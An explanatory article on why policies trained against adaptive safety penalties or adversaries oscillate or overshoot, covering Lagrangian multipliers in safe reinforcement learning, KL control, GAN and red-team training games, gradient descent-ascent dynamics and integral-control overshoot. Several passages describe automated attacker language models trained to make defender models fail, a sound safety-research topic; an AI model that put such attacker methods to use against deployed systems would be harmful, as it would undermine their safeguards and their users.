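# Instability when a policy is trained against an adaptive safety penalty or adversary

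## What is being trained, and what counts as instability?

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, by scoring the results of its actions with a number called the reward and adjusting the model towards actions that scored well. The policy may control a robot's joints or write a chatbot's answers. Reward alone seldom covers safety, so many methods add a second component, the enforcer, which penalizes or challenges the policy and adapts during training. The enforcer can be as simple as one penalty weight that rises whenever the policy breaks a limit. It can also be a neural network, such as an attacker model that searches for prompts that make a language model misbehave.

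When a policy is trained against an adaptive penalty or adversary, its objective changes in response to what the policy just did, whereas a fixed penalty keeps the objective the same. The policy and the enforcer may settle down, but they can also overshoot, oscillate or diverge.

### Reward, cost and cost limit

The usual mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step, a number that measures unsafe behaviour, and a cost limit d. Write π for the policy, J_R(π) for the total reward it collects on average and J_C(π) for its average total cost. The problem, as Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian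 Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is then to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Both totals usually discount the future: a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its face value, with γ a little below 1.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, ran their experiments in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks. A robot crosses an arena to reach a goal, and touching a hazard on the way adds to the cost. Hazards often lie on the direct route, so earning reward conflicts with keeping cost low. A cost limit of 25 applies to the average over episodes, so one episode at 100 and three at zero would meet it.

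### The Lagrangian, and λ as a price

A fixed penalty per unit of cost would be simpler, but somebody has to pick its size. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a collision penalty of 100: a policy that expects to gain more than that by colliding may still collide. The Lagrangian method lets training find the size instead. It folds the limit into one expression,

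L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The policy changes to raise L, and the Lagrange multiplier λ changes to lower it. In practice that means measuring the cost after a batch of experience and setting

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a step size. Cost above the limit raises λ, and cost below the limit lowers it.

Bista describes λ as a learned price and, in the same book, gives the example of a drone that relays network traffic and has three options. Relative to what the policy would expect in that state, flying to a crowded spot at high power adds 5.2 in reward and 1.4 in cost, hovering adds 2.8 and 0.2, and flying to the charger adds 0.7 in reward and reduces cost by 0.5. The net value of each option is its reward minus λ times its cost. At λ = 4 the net values are −0.4, 2.0 and 2.7, so the charger is best. At λ = 1 they are 3.8, 2.6 and 1.2, which reverses the order.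 Hovering is best only when λ is between 2 and 3, so a drift in λ from just below 2 to just above 3 switches the preferred behaviour from reckless to timid.

The right penalty multiplier, λ, depends on how much reward the policy gives up when the cost limit tightens. If R(C) is the best return achievable at cost C, a policy trained with a fixed λ maximises R(C) − λC, so it settles where the slope of R(C) equals λ. Spoor and colleagues traced these curves for eight tasks by training with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, and found that the slopes differed a great deal. With the fixed multiplier they picked for each limit, relaxing the limit from 10 to 25 raised the average return from 5.8 to 23.8 in a goal-reaching task, but only from 43.4 to 45.2 in a circling task. The reason to let λ adapt is that nobody knows the slope before training, and it can differ between limits within one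 task.

### Saddle points and gradient descent-ascent

The target of this process is a saddle point, a pair of settings from which neither player can gain by moving alone. With θ for the policy's parameters, the pair (θ*, λ*) is a saddle point if

L(θ, λ*) ≤ L(θ*, λ*) ≤ L(θ*, λ) for every θ and every λ ≥ 0.

At a saddle point either the cost sits exactly on the limit, or the limit doesn't bind and λ* is zero.

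Gradient descent-ascent is the simplest way to look for one. Each player takes a small step along its own slope:

θ ← θ + α ∂L/∂θ and λ ← max(0, λ − η ∂L/∂λ).

Since ∂L/∂λ equals −(J_C − d), the λ step is the same multiplier rule as before. Both steps are zero at a saddle point, but the players can rotate around it instead of approaching it.

### KL divergence and the reference model

Language-model training usually carries another penalty, which holds the policy near a reference model. The reference is a frozen copy of the language model, typically from just before reinforcement learning began. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution over outputs lies from another:

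KL(π‖π_ref) = average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over answers y that the policy π gives to prompt x.

Suppose the reference model picks each of two answers half the time, and the policy picks them 90% and 10% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. It is zero only when the two distributions match. Training maximises the average reward minus β × KL, where β is the KL coefficient.

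Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted the penalty partly because their reward was a model fitted to human judgments, and they could trust it only on text similar to its training data. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so for some experiments they adjusted β during training to enforce a target divergence. They raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when it was below, by at most 2% per update.

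*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) combines the two devices. It formulates safety-constrained language-model training as a single saddle-point problem with a fixed β and an adaptive λ for each safety requirement.

### How the setups compare

In robotics, a simulator typically provides the cost, but for a language model somebody has to build one. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and fitted a reward model to the first set of rankings and a cost model to the second. They then alternated between updating λ and updating the language model. They ran this procedure for three rounds with fresh annotations, so the cost model also changed, but only between rounds.

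Most Lagrangian methods keep one λ per limit. But when the limit must hold in every state separately, a network has to produce a λ for each state. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this worsens the oscillation that already occurs with a single λ. One reason is that the network generalises from hazards to neighbouring safe states and penalises those too.

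In other setups the enforcer is a network from the start. A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a generator, which produces images or other data, with a discriminator, which learns to distinguish the generator's output from real examples. The generator corresponds to the policy and is rewarded for fooling the discriminator. Red-team loops train a defender language model against an attacker model that writes prompts to make the defender fail.

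Researchers disagree about whether the red-team game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) formulates the game as zero-sum. A reward model scores each exchange from −1 to 1, and the defender tries to maximise this score while the attacker tries to minimise it. The training itself is not quite zero-sum, because it adds side rewards, including one that only the attacker can earn, for preserving the intent of the request it rewrites.

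*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) objects that a zero-sum attacker's task is too easy, because the attacker succeeds by making the defender produce gibberish. The paper's own attacker earns its reward when the defender treats a harmful request as benign or a benign request as harmful. The objection seems weaker against the rewards Liu and colleagues use in practice, because a harmfulness classifier would presumably rate gibberish as harmless and so reward the defender. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a report on OpenAI's automated attacker, describes rewards that are typically asymmetric, in that the attacker must cause a valid failure while the defenders must also finish their original task.

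| Setup | What adapts | Signal that drives it | One number or a network | Zero-sum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian safe reinforcement learning | λ | Measured cost minus the limit | Usually one number per limit | Yes, with L as the shared objective |
| Adaptive KL control | β | Measured KL divergence relative to a target | One number | Not posed as a game, though β moves as a multiplier on KL would |
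| Language model under a learned safety cost | λ | Average score from the cost model, minus the limit | One number, with a network supplying the signal | Yes, with L as the shared objective |
| GAN | Discriminator | Its errors in separating real from generated data | Network | Yes in the original form; no under a common alternative generator loss |
| Red-team loop | Attacker model | Attacks that make the defender fail | Network | Yes for Liu and colleagues, no for Paulus and colleagues or Wallace and colleagues |

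The last column matters because a saddle point requires a single shared objective. When the players' rewards are not exact opposites, the counterpart is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can improve its own reward by changing its strategy alone. Results about saddle points don't automatically apply in that case.

### Kinds of instability

People use "unstable" for several behaviours that call for different remedies. The invented readings below are costs at eight successive checkpoints of a run with a cost limit of 25. The last column gives the sum of the amounts by which the cost exceeds the limit, a score that Stooke and colleagues use for whole training runs.

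| Behaviour | Cost at eight checkpoints | Pattern | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | 5, 15, 24, 31, 28, 26, 25, 25 | Passes the limit, then returns to it | 10 |
| Decaying oscillation | 45, 13, 32, 21, 28, 23, 26, 24 | Each swing is about 0.6 times the last | 31 |
| Sustained oscillation | 45, 5, 45, 5, 45, 5, 45, 5 | Swings keep the size they started with | 80 |
| Limit cycle, small start | 27, 20, 33, 16, 35, 15, 35, 15 | Swings grow to a fixed size | 30 |
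| Limit cycle, large start | 45, 10, 37, 14, 35, 15, 35, 15 | Swings shrink to the same fixed size | 52 |
| Divergence | 28, 21, 30, 18, 35, 12, 43, 1 | Each swing is about a third larger than the last | 36 |
| Plain noise | 27, 24, 22, 26, 28, 23, 25, 26 | No regular period | 7 |

A limit cycle can look identical to other sustained oscillations in a single run, so distinguishing them requires comparing runs with different starting points. A limit cycle draws runs that start nearby onto the same orbit, whereas in the sustained row, a run that started at 30 would swing between 30 and 20 forever. Theory allows for both. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) proves that in a broad class of zero-sum games, gradient descent-ascent can cycle, return repeatedly to the neighbourhood of its starting point,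 or settle at a false equilibrium.

*The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (2020) gives a small example with two limit cycles. The one nearer the solution repels any run that comes close. The paper concludes that convergence in these problems does not guarantee a good solution. It was still an open question at the time whether such cycles occur in large GANs.

Divergence in the strict sense rarely lasts in constrained training, because neither the cost nor λ can fall below zero. In that row, the cost would rise to about 57 on the next swing and reach zero on the downward swing after it. From then on the run may look like a limit cycle, although the underlying fault is that the swings grow.

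Noise is the easiest of these to mistake for something else, because the cost at every checkpoint is estimated from a finite sample. Plotting λ beside the cost helps to identify it. When an accumulating penalty drives the swings, λ peaks about a quarter of a period after the cost, whereas sampling noise produces no steady lag. Stooke and colleagues observed the quarter-period lag in a simulated four-legged robot.

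### Why instability is a safety problem

When a policy learns in the real world, exceeding the limit during training does real damage; Stooke and colleagues mention wear on a robot and its surroundings. They therefore ask for the limit to hold at every update, J_C(π_k) ≤ d for all k. The sustained oscillation in the table fails this standard badly, with a total excess of 80, even though its average cost is exactly 25. Total excess measures harm so far and is a poor guide to what comes next. The diverging run scores only 36 because its early swings were small. Excess cost during training may harm nobody if the policy learns in simulation, or if it is a language model whose training answers reach no user.

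The final model is a concern in every case. Many convergence guarantees cover only the average iterate, which is the average over all the models produced during training, but Li and colleagues point out that developers ship the last iterate. In the sustained row, that model has a cost of 45 or 5, depending on when training stopped, and never the average of 25. Stopping at 5 is safe but wastes reward. Averaging the network weights doesn't reliably help, because cost is not a linear function of the weights. Drawing a saved model at random for each episode would bring the average cost to 25, but it would use the unsafe model half the time. A developer can also choose a good checkpoint by hand if the cost estimates are accurate enough to distinguish a good policy from a lucky measurement.

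*Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) suggests that instability can persist after training. Two Lagrangian policies learned to change lanes, overtake and cross intersections. The fraction of unsafe behaviour oscillated during training in every scenario, and the finished policies drove unstably in vehicle-in-the-loop tests. The paper attributes the instability to a fast-growing λ, which scales up the policy's gradient after each violation. However, the study used a single random seed, and the Lagrangian policies were baselines for a competing method, so the link between the oscillation in training and the unstable driving remains tentative.

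## Why do a learner and an adversary circle each other instead of settling?

Training can swing back and forth even in a game with exact gradients where each player controls a single number, so swings don't require noise or a badly designed reward. That game is worth working through because a Lagrangian looks much like it near its solution.

### From the Lagrangian to L = xy

Let x = d − J_C be the policy's slack, meaning how far its cost lies below the limit, and let y = λ − λ* be the error in the penalty. Close to the limit, the curve of best return against cost is roughly a straight line with slope λ*. Gaining x of slack therefore loses λ*x in return and saves λx in penalty. Apart from a constant, this leaves

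L = xy.

The policy moves x to raise L, and the enforcer moves y to lower it. The only saddle point is (0, 0), where the cost equals the limit and λ has the right value.

The slope of L is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so x changes in proportion to y, and y changes in proportion to −x. If λ is above λ*, the policy builds up slack. Slack lowers λ, but the policy keeps adding slack until λ reaches λ*, and by then the slack is at its largest. λ therefore keeps falling below λ*, and the policy starts to use up the slack. When the cost returns to the limit, λ is at its furthest from λ*, so the cost is changing fastest as it crosses the limit.

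With infinitely small steps, x² + y² changes at the rate 2xy − 2xy = 0. The pair moves around a circle forever.

### Simultaneous, alternating and optimistic steps

Real training takes finite steps. If both players move at once, using each other's old values, the rule is

x ← x + αy and y ← y − αx.

Each step is at right angles to the line from the saddle point, so by Pythagoras it increases the distance from that point by a factor of √(1 + α²). From (1, 0) with α = 0.1, the first three steps lead to (1, −0.1), (0.99, −0.2) and (0.97, −0.299). A lap takes about 63 steps and ends 37% further out than it began. After 1,000 steps, the distance has grown about 145-fold. Cutting α to 0.01 and taking 10,000 steps covers about the same number of laps, and the distance still grows by 65%.

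When the players alternate, the first updates x ← x + αy, and the second then updates y ← y − αx using the new x. This stops the growth. Substituting the updates shows that x² + αxy + y² stays exactly constant, which keeps the pair on a slightly squashed circle. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) derives both the growth and the bounded cycling. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) extends the bounded cycling result to alternating play in adversarial games more generally. These cycles aren't limit cycles, because each starting point has its own orbit.

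Optimistic steps use a forecast. Each player replaces the latest gradient with twice the latest gradient minus the one before:

x_{t+1} = x_t + α(2y_t − y_{t−1}) and y_{t+1} = y_t − α(2x_t − x_{t−1}).

On a smooth orbit, 2y_t − y_{t−1} is close to y_{t+1}, so each player responds to where the other is about to be. A perfect forecast would divide the distance to the equilibrium by √(1 + α²) at each step, the same factor by which simultaneous steps multiply it. Extragradient steps get their forecast by taking a trial step and using the gradient found there, which requires two gradient computations per update.

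Each rule multiplies the current state by a fixed matrix, so the rules can be compared by the eigenvalues of their matrices. Complex eigenvalues make the state rotate. Their modulus is the factor by which the distance to the equilibrium changes per step in the long run, so a rule converges only if every modulus is below 1.

| Step rule | Eigenvalues | Largest modulus at α = 0.1 | Distance after 1,000 steps, starting from 1 |
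|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 ± iα | 1.0050 | 145 |
| Alternating | 1 − α²/2 ± iα√(1 − α²/4) | 1 | Within about 5% of 1 |
| Optimistic | (1 + √(1 − 4α²))/2 ± iα and (1 − √(1 − 4α²))/2 ± iα | 0.9949 | 0.006 |
| Extragradient | 1 − α² ± iα | 0.9950 | 0.007 |

The optimistic rule has four eigenvalues because each update also uses the previous step's gradient. The second pair has modulus 0.1 here, so its effect vanishes almost immediately. On this game, the rule diverges once α exceeds 1/√3, or about 0.58. It also amplifies noise, because twice one gradient minus another has five times the variance of a single gradient if each carries independent noise.

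Tuning the step sizes of plain gradient descent-ascent doesn't make the players settle. Shugart and Altschuler (2025) point out in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* that the determinant of the update matrix is 1 + αη, where α and η are the two players' step sizes. The determinant is the factor by which each update scales areas, so when both step sizes are positive, the area covered by a set of starting points grows with every update.

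### Curvature damps the rotation, and λ has none

Most games have something besides the xy term. Suppose each player also loses from straying far from zero, whatever the other does:

L = xy − (μ/2)x² + (μ/2)y².

The constant μ is the curvature. Simultaneous steps now have eigenvalues 1 − αμ ± iα, and their squared modulus is (1 − αμ)² + α². This is below 1 when α²(1 + μ²) < 2αμ, which gives the stability condition

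α < 2μ/(1 + μ²).

With μ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.198, so training with α = 0.1 converges, and 1,000 steps shrink the distance to 0.007 of its starting value. With μ = 0.01, the threshold falls to 0.02, and the same α makes the distance grow about 54-fold over 1,000 steps. Reducing α restores convergence, but even the best step size for μ = 0.01 takes about 14,000 steps to halve the distance.

*On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm* (2024) proves a general version of this result. Simultaneous steps converge exponentially if the step size is at most the curvature divided by 4K², where K bounds how fast the gradient can change. Here K² is 1 + μ², so the guarantee covers step sizes up to an eighth of the true threshold. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion from the eigenvalues, showing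 that the more rotation outweighs curvature, the slower the convergence, even with the best step size.

A Lagrangian can have curvature only on the policy's side, because λ appears only to the first power in J_R − λ(J_C − d), which makes the second derivative with respect to λ zero. Removing the enforcer's term from the game above leaves L = xy − (μ/2)x², and the squared modulus becomes 1 − αμ + α². For small μ, the game now converges only if α < μ, about half the previous limit. At μ = 0.1 and α = 0.1 the modulus is exactly 1, so the run that previously shrank to 0.007 now circles indefinitely. If the policy's step size is α and the multiplier's is η, the condition is η < μ for any reasonably small α, so the penalty must move slowly relative to the policy's curvature.

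That curvature comes from the bend in the curve of return against cost, but sometimes the curve is a straight line. Bista's drone, for example, can fly to the crowded spot at a cost of 1.4 or hover at a cost of 0.2. Under a limit of 0.8, the best policy mixes the two equally. All mixtures of the two lie on a straight line, so μ is zero and the game is exactly xy until the policy reaches a pure choice. The same is true of linear programs in general. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) note in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that replacing a linear program's constraints with multipliers produces a game that is linear in each player's variables.

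### Why the average can converge when the last iterate does not

The orbit surrounds the saddle point, so averaging over many laps should land near it. The update rule shows this directly. With alternating steps each change in y equals −αx, so adding up T steps gives

average of x = (y_0 − y_T)/(αT).

If y stays bounded, the average of x goes to zero at a rate of 1/T. With α = 0.1 and a starting distance of 1, the average slack after 1,000 steps is at most about 0.02, although the slack still swings between roughly −1 and 1. With simultaneous steps, y grows exponentially and the average of x diverges with it.

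The same sum works for a real multiplier. Each update raises λ by at least η(J_C − d), since clipping at zero can only make λ larger. The average excess cost over T updates is therefore at most (λ_T − λ_0)/(ηT). The argument doesn't depend on the policy's shape, so it also holds for a neural network, as long as λ stays bounded and the cost measurements are accurate. But it bounds only the average cost of the policies produced during training, not the cost of any single policy, even one made by averaging their weights.

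Jensen's inequality guarantees that the cost at the average x is no higher than the average cost, but it requires cost to be a convex function of x. Convex-concave games have the right shape for both players, because L is concave or linear for the player who raises it and convex or linear for the player who lowers it. In these games, averages also have guarantees for the whole objective. These guarantees come from no-regret learning, in which each player does nearly as well over time as it would have with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Developers of superhuman poker programs used no-regret methods. A poker strategy is a table of probabilities, so averaging two tables gives another sensible strategy.

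Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) show in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* that the players' average strategies converge faster when the players take turns updating. In zero-sum games where the equilibrium gives every option positive probability, the error of that average falls like 1/T over T alternating steps. Their numerical worst-case analysis suggests that it falls only like 1/√T when the players update simultaneously. Cutting the error tenfold would then take a hundred times as many simultaneous steps, compared with ten times as many alternating ones.

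The argument for averaging fails for neural-network weights. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both return the input unchanged, but their average, (0, 0), always returns zero. Two well-behaved policies can thus average to a useless one. *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning* (Lei, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) identifies the same problem for GANs, where Jensen's inequality no longer applies. Averaging checkpoints that lie close together can work well in practice, though no theorem guarantees it, so Shugart and Altschuler's description of averaged GANs as "nonsensical models" seems too strong as a general rule.

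### What the theorems guarantee

Results for the last iterate depend heavily on the shape of the game. In the table below, κ is the ratio of the fastest possible change in the gradient to the smallest curvature, so a game with a large κ is hard. Shugart and Altschuler collect most of the rates in the table.

| Game (no constraints) | Gradient descent-ascent | Optimistic form |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, such as L = xy | Simultaneous steps diverge; alternating steps cycle | Last iterate converges exponentially |
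| Smooth and convex-concave | No general guarantee | Squared gradient at the last iterate falls like 1/T |
| Smooth, with curvature on both sides | Converges; steps needed scale with κ² (simultaneous) or κ^1.5 (alternating) | Converges; steps needed scale with κ |
| Neither convex nor concave | Converges from near a strictly stable point, which need not be a solution | The same, with at least as many stable points |

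The table assumes exact gradients and small enough steps, and it leaves out the constraints that λ can't go below zero and probabilities must sum to one. For games over probabilities with a unique equilibrium, *Last-Iterate Convergence* proves that the last iterate converges to the equilibrium under an optimistic rule that multiplies probabilities instead of adding to them, if the step is small enough. The proof doesn't show how small. A designer could also make only the multiplier's update optimistic, but these theorems don't cover that case.

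Results from 2025 and 2026 show that simpler methods can also converge. Shugart and Altschuler prove this for gradient descent-ascent without any added forecast, provided some of its steps are negative. On L = xy, the policy steps forwards by h while the enforcer steps backwards by h, and then they swap. Each pair of updates multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by 1 − h², with no rotation. For h = 0.1, this leaves 0.007 of the initial distance after 1,000 steps. For general convex-concave games, they need a different, randomized schedule, and their guarantee covers only the best iterate reached.

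Negative momentum, which subtracts a fraction of the previous move, also converges on bilinear games if the players alternate, as Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues showed. *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization* (Shugart, Wang and Altschuler, 2026) extends this to all smooth convex-concave games, using a fixed step and a momentum of −1/2. Its bound applies to the squared gradient at a randomly chosen iterate. If the game has curvature for both players, the bound applies to the last iterate, with the same κ rate as optimism. Treating the players differently may be valuable in itself. *Min-Max Optimization Is Strictly Easier Than Variational Inequalities* (2025) finds that methods that do so can converge faster than any first-order method that treats them alike, including optimism.

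In *Last-iterate convergence rates for min-max optimization*, Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) instead have both players jointly reduce the squared size of the gradient. One of their theorems covers objectives that are linear in one player's parameters, as a Lagrangian is in λ. But it assumes that both players have the same number of parameters, so it doesn't directly cover a large network facing a single multiplier.

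### When the players are neural networks

The objective is rarely concave in the policy's weights, and if the enforcer is also a network, it is rarely convex in the enforcer's weights either. Training can then fail in three ways.

Optimism removes the circling around a genuine saddle point, but it doesn't exclude false solutions. In *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) call a stationary point stable if no eigenvalue of the update there has modulus above 1. They prove that, for small steps, every local saddle point is stable under gradient descent-ascent if the game there isn't purely rotational. Every point that is stable under gradient descent-ascent is also stable under the optimistic form. Neither converse holds, so under both methods some stable points aren't local saddle points. They also show that both methods avoid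 unstable points from almost every start, though the optimistic result requires an extra condition on second derivatives.

Suppose L = −x² + 2xy − y²/2, where the policy raises L through x and the enforcer lowers it through y. Simultaneous steps with α = 0.1 shrink the distance to (0, 0) by about 4% per step, so training appears to succeed. But with the policy frozen at x = 0, L is −y²/2, and the enforcer can lower it by moving y in either direction. The policy counters these moves early during training. Because it stops adapting after deployment, an attacker can then exploit this weakness.

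**Recurrence.** The cycling theorem by Flokas and colleagues concerns "hidden" bilinear games, in which each player trains a network's parameters and the two networks' outputs enter a bilinear game. In continuous time, these games conserve an energy-like quantity, analogous to x² + y² above. When each player has two options and the equilibrium mixes them, the motion is typically periodic. With more options, as in rock-paper-scissors, almost every run repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its start without exactly repeating. Finite simultaneous steps make the energy grow, as they do for xy. False equilibria arise when a network gets stuck where its output no longer responds to its parameters.

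Curvature also helps here if it is in the outputs. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021), in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, prove that the continuous-time dynamics converge to the hidden game's solution if that game is strictly curved for at least one player and the solution is reachable from the starting point. Adding a small regularizing term supplies the curvature but slightly shifts the solution. A KL penalty on a language model is strictly curved in the model's output probabilities, so it might supply the curvature too. But the theorem assumes that separate parameters control each output, which isn't true of a language model.

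**Limit cycles.** A penalty with a single multiplier is enough to produce one. Suppose that the policy does better well away from the limit, on either side, than exactly on it. A robot might earn more by going fully around a hazard or straight through it than by a half-hearted detour. A simple game with this feature is

L = xy + x²/2 − x⁴/12.

In continuous time, x changes at the rate y + x − x³/3, and y changes at the rate −x. This is the van der Pol oscillator, a textbook example of a limit cycle. From any start except x = y = 0, x ends up swinging between about −2 and 2. The game has no saddle point, so better optimization can't find one. Letting the policy choose between the two routes at random would straighten the curve and remove the cause.

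A learner and an adversary can circle each other forever even when both meet a condition that guarantees convergence for a single learner. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition requires a player's slope to be large whenever the player is far from its best response. In *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, Mourrat (2026) constructs a smooth game that meets this condition on both sides and has a single saddle point. Runs that start near the saddle point converge, but runs from a whole region of other starting points circle forever. Their orbits form a family of neighbouring cycles, none of which attracts nearby runs. The proof is for continuous time, and Mourrat expects the result to carry over to finite steps but leaves that proof to later work.

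Changing the algorithm does not remove the difficulty in general. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that can only query a game's value and gradient at chosen points. These methods search for an approximate stationary point, where neither player can improve much by following its gradient. When a single learner minimises a function, the number of queries needed grows only with the square of the accuracy. In a game that is neither convex nor concave, it grows exponentially in either the accuracy or the number of parameters. An earlier 2026 result showed that the problem is computationally hard if a standard conjecture holds, but the new bound does not depend on any conjecture. It is a worst-case bound, so the games that arise in practice may be easier.

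The bound applies to games in which both players are networks, such as a defender against an attacker model. It doesn't apply to a Lagrangian whose multipliers have an upper limit, because L is linear in λ. Bernasconi and colleagues note that when one player's optimization problem is convex, existing algorithms find a suitable local solution in a polynomial number of queries.

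## Why does an accumulating penalty overshoot its limit?

The standard update adds η(J_C − d) to λ after every batch. λ is therefore a running total of past violations, less any time spent under the limit. Leaving aside the floor at zero, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, write it as

λ_t = λ_0 + η × (sum of J_C − d over all earlier policies).

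Engineers call this integral control, and they call the step size η the integral gain, K_I. A heater under integral control sets its power by adding up how far the room has been below the target temperature and for how long. When the room reaches the target, that total is at its highest, so the heater is running at its highest power.

λ has the same problem. It keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. It peaks just as the cost reaches the limit, and it comes down only after the policy has spent time below the limit. A long unsafe spell at the start of training makes this worse, because λ has longer to build up.

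The running total also makes some violation unavoidable. Each update raises λ by at most K_I times the current excess, so moving λ from 0 to its correct value λ* requires a total excess of at least λ*/K_I, however well the policy learns.

*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear overshoot outside reinforcement learning, in an image classifier trained with a limit on the share of its parameters that could be active. With limits of 70%, 50% and 30%, the standard update left about 57%, 33% and 16% active at the end of training. At the 30% limit, the overshoot lowered training accuracy by about 1.5 points compared with a damped update. Measurement noise can't explain the result, because the share is known exactly at every step.

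### A policy with one parameter

Suppose a policy has a single parameter x, which is also its cost. The cost limit is 1, but reward is highest at x = 2. Training should minimise ½(x − 2)² subject to x = 1. The Lagrangian, written for minimisation, is

½(x − 2)² + λ(x − 1).

With very small steps, x moves down its slope and λ moves up its own:

ẋ = 2 − x − λ and λ̇ = K_I(x − 1),

where a dot means a rate of change. Both rates are zero at x = 1 and λ = 1, so λ* is 1. If λ stayed fixed, x would close about 63% of the gap to its best value in one unit of time.

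Differentiating the first equation gives ẍ = −ẋ − λ̇, and substituting the second gives

ẍ + ẋ + K_I(x − 1) = 0.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The accumulating penalty acts as the spring, pulling x towards the limit, and a larger K_I makes the spring stiffer. The friction term ẋ has a coefficient of 1 because the curvature of ½(x − 2)² is 1.

### The general oscillator

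Platt and Barr (1987), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, derived the same behaviour for any number of parameters. They minimise f(x) subject to g(x) = 0; in safe reinforcement learning, f would be the negative of the reward and g would be J_C − d. With the gain K_I included, as Stooke and colleagues write it, the result is

ẍ + Aẋ + K_I g(x)∇g = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

The matrix A is the friction. It adds the curvature of the objective to the curvature of the constraint, weighted by λ. To show when the swings die out, Platt and Barr define an energy, which with the gain included is

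E = ½|ẋ|² + ½K_I g(x)².

The energy's rate of change is −ẋᵀAẋ. If A is positive definite, it damps movement in every direction, and the energy falls until the parameters stop moving with the constraint satisfied. The proof also requires the parameters and λ to stay bounded. A is always positive definite when the objective is quadratic with positive curvature in every direction and the constraint is linear.

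Without enough curvature to damp them, the swings can continue. Platt and Barr found undamped oscillations when they tried to recover a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column, from a noisy signal. Their objective was linear, so it contributed no damping. The only curved constraint forced each entry to be 0 or 1, and its damping could be positive or negative depending on the sign of its multiplier. They had to change the method to make it converge. Later methods damp the same kind of oscillation by adding penalty terms that respond to the current violation or to its rate of change.

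### What K_I does in the example

The damping ratio ζ compares the actual friction with the least friction that would prevent swinging. In the example,

ζ = 1/(2√K_I).

The control-engineering course notes *Second-order performance* give the overshoot for a start from rest, as a fraction of the starting distance, as exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)). At K_I = 4, the damping ratio ζ is 0.25, so the overshoot is 44%. A run starting from x = 2 and λ = 0 goes as follows.

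| Time | x (limit 1) | λ (correct value 1) | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | Reward is at its highest and there is no penalty |
| 0.26 | 1.88 | 1.00 | λ is already correct, but x has barely moved |
| 0.94 | 1.00 | 2.25 | The cost meets the limit as λ peaks |
| 1.62 | 0.56 | 1.44 | x is at its lowest, and λ is still too high |
| 2.56 | 1.00 | 0.45 | The cost returns to the limit with λ too low |
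| 3.24 | 1.20 | 0.80 | The policy is violating the limit again |

The penalty λ reaches its correct value after 0.26 units of time, but x is still far above the limit, so λ keeps growing. By the time the cost meets the limit, λ is more than twice its correct value. Each later swing is 44% as large as the one before.

Starting λ at the correct value doesn't prevent the overshoot. From x = 2 and λ = 1, x falls to 0.49, which is lower than before, because λ accumulates in the same way from a higher starting value. Stooke and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, even a lucky initial λ may drift away from the right value, because each update only partly optimises the policy.

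At K_I = 0.25, the damping ratio is exactly 1, which engineers call critical damping. From the original start, x now approaches 1 without crossing it, and λ rises smoothly to 1. But the approach is slow. x is still at 1.80 when the faster run reaches its lowest point, and it takes about 12 units of time to settle within 0.02 of the limit, compared with about 7 at K_I = 4.

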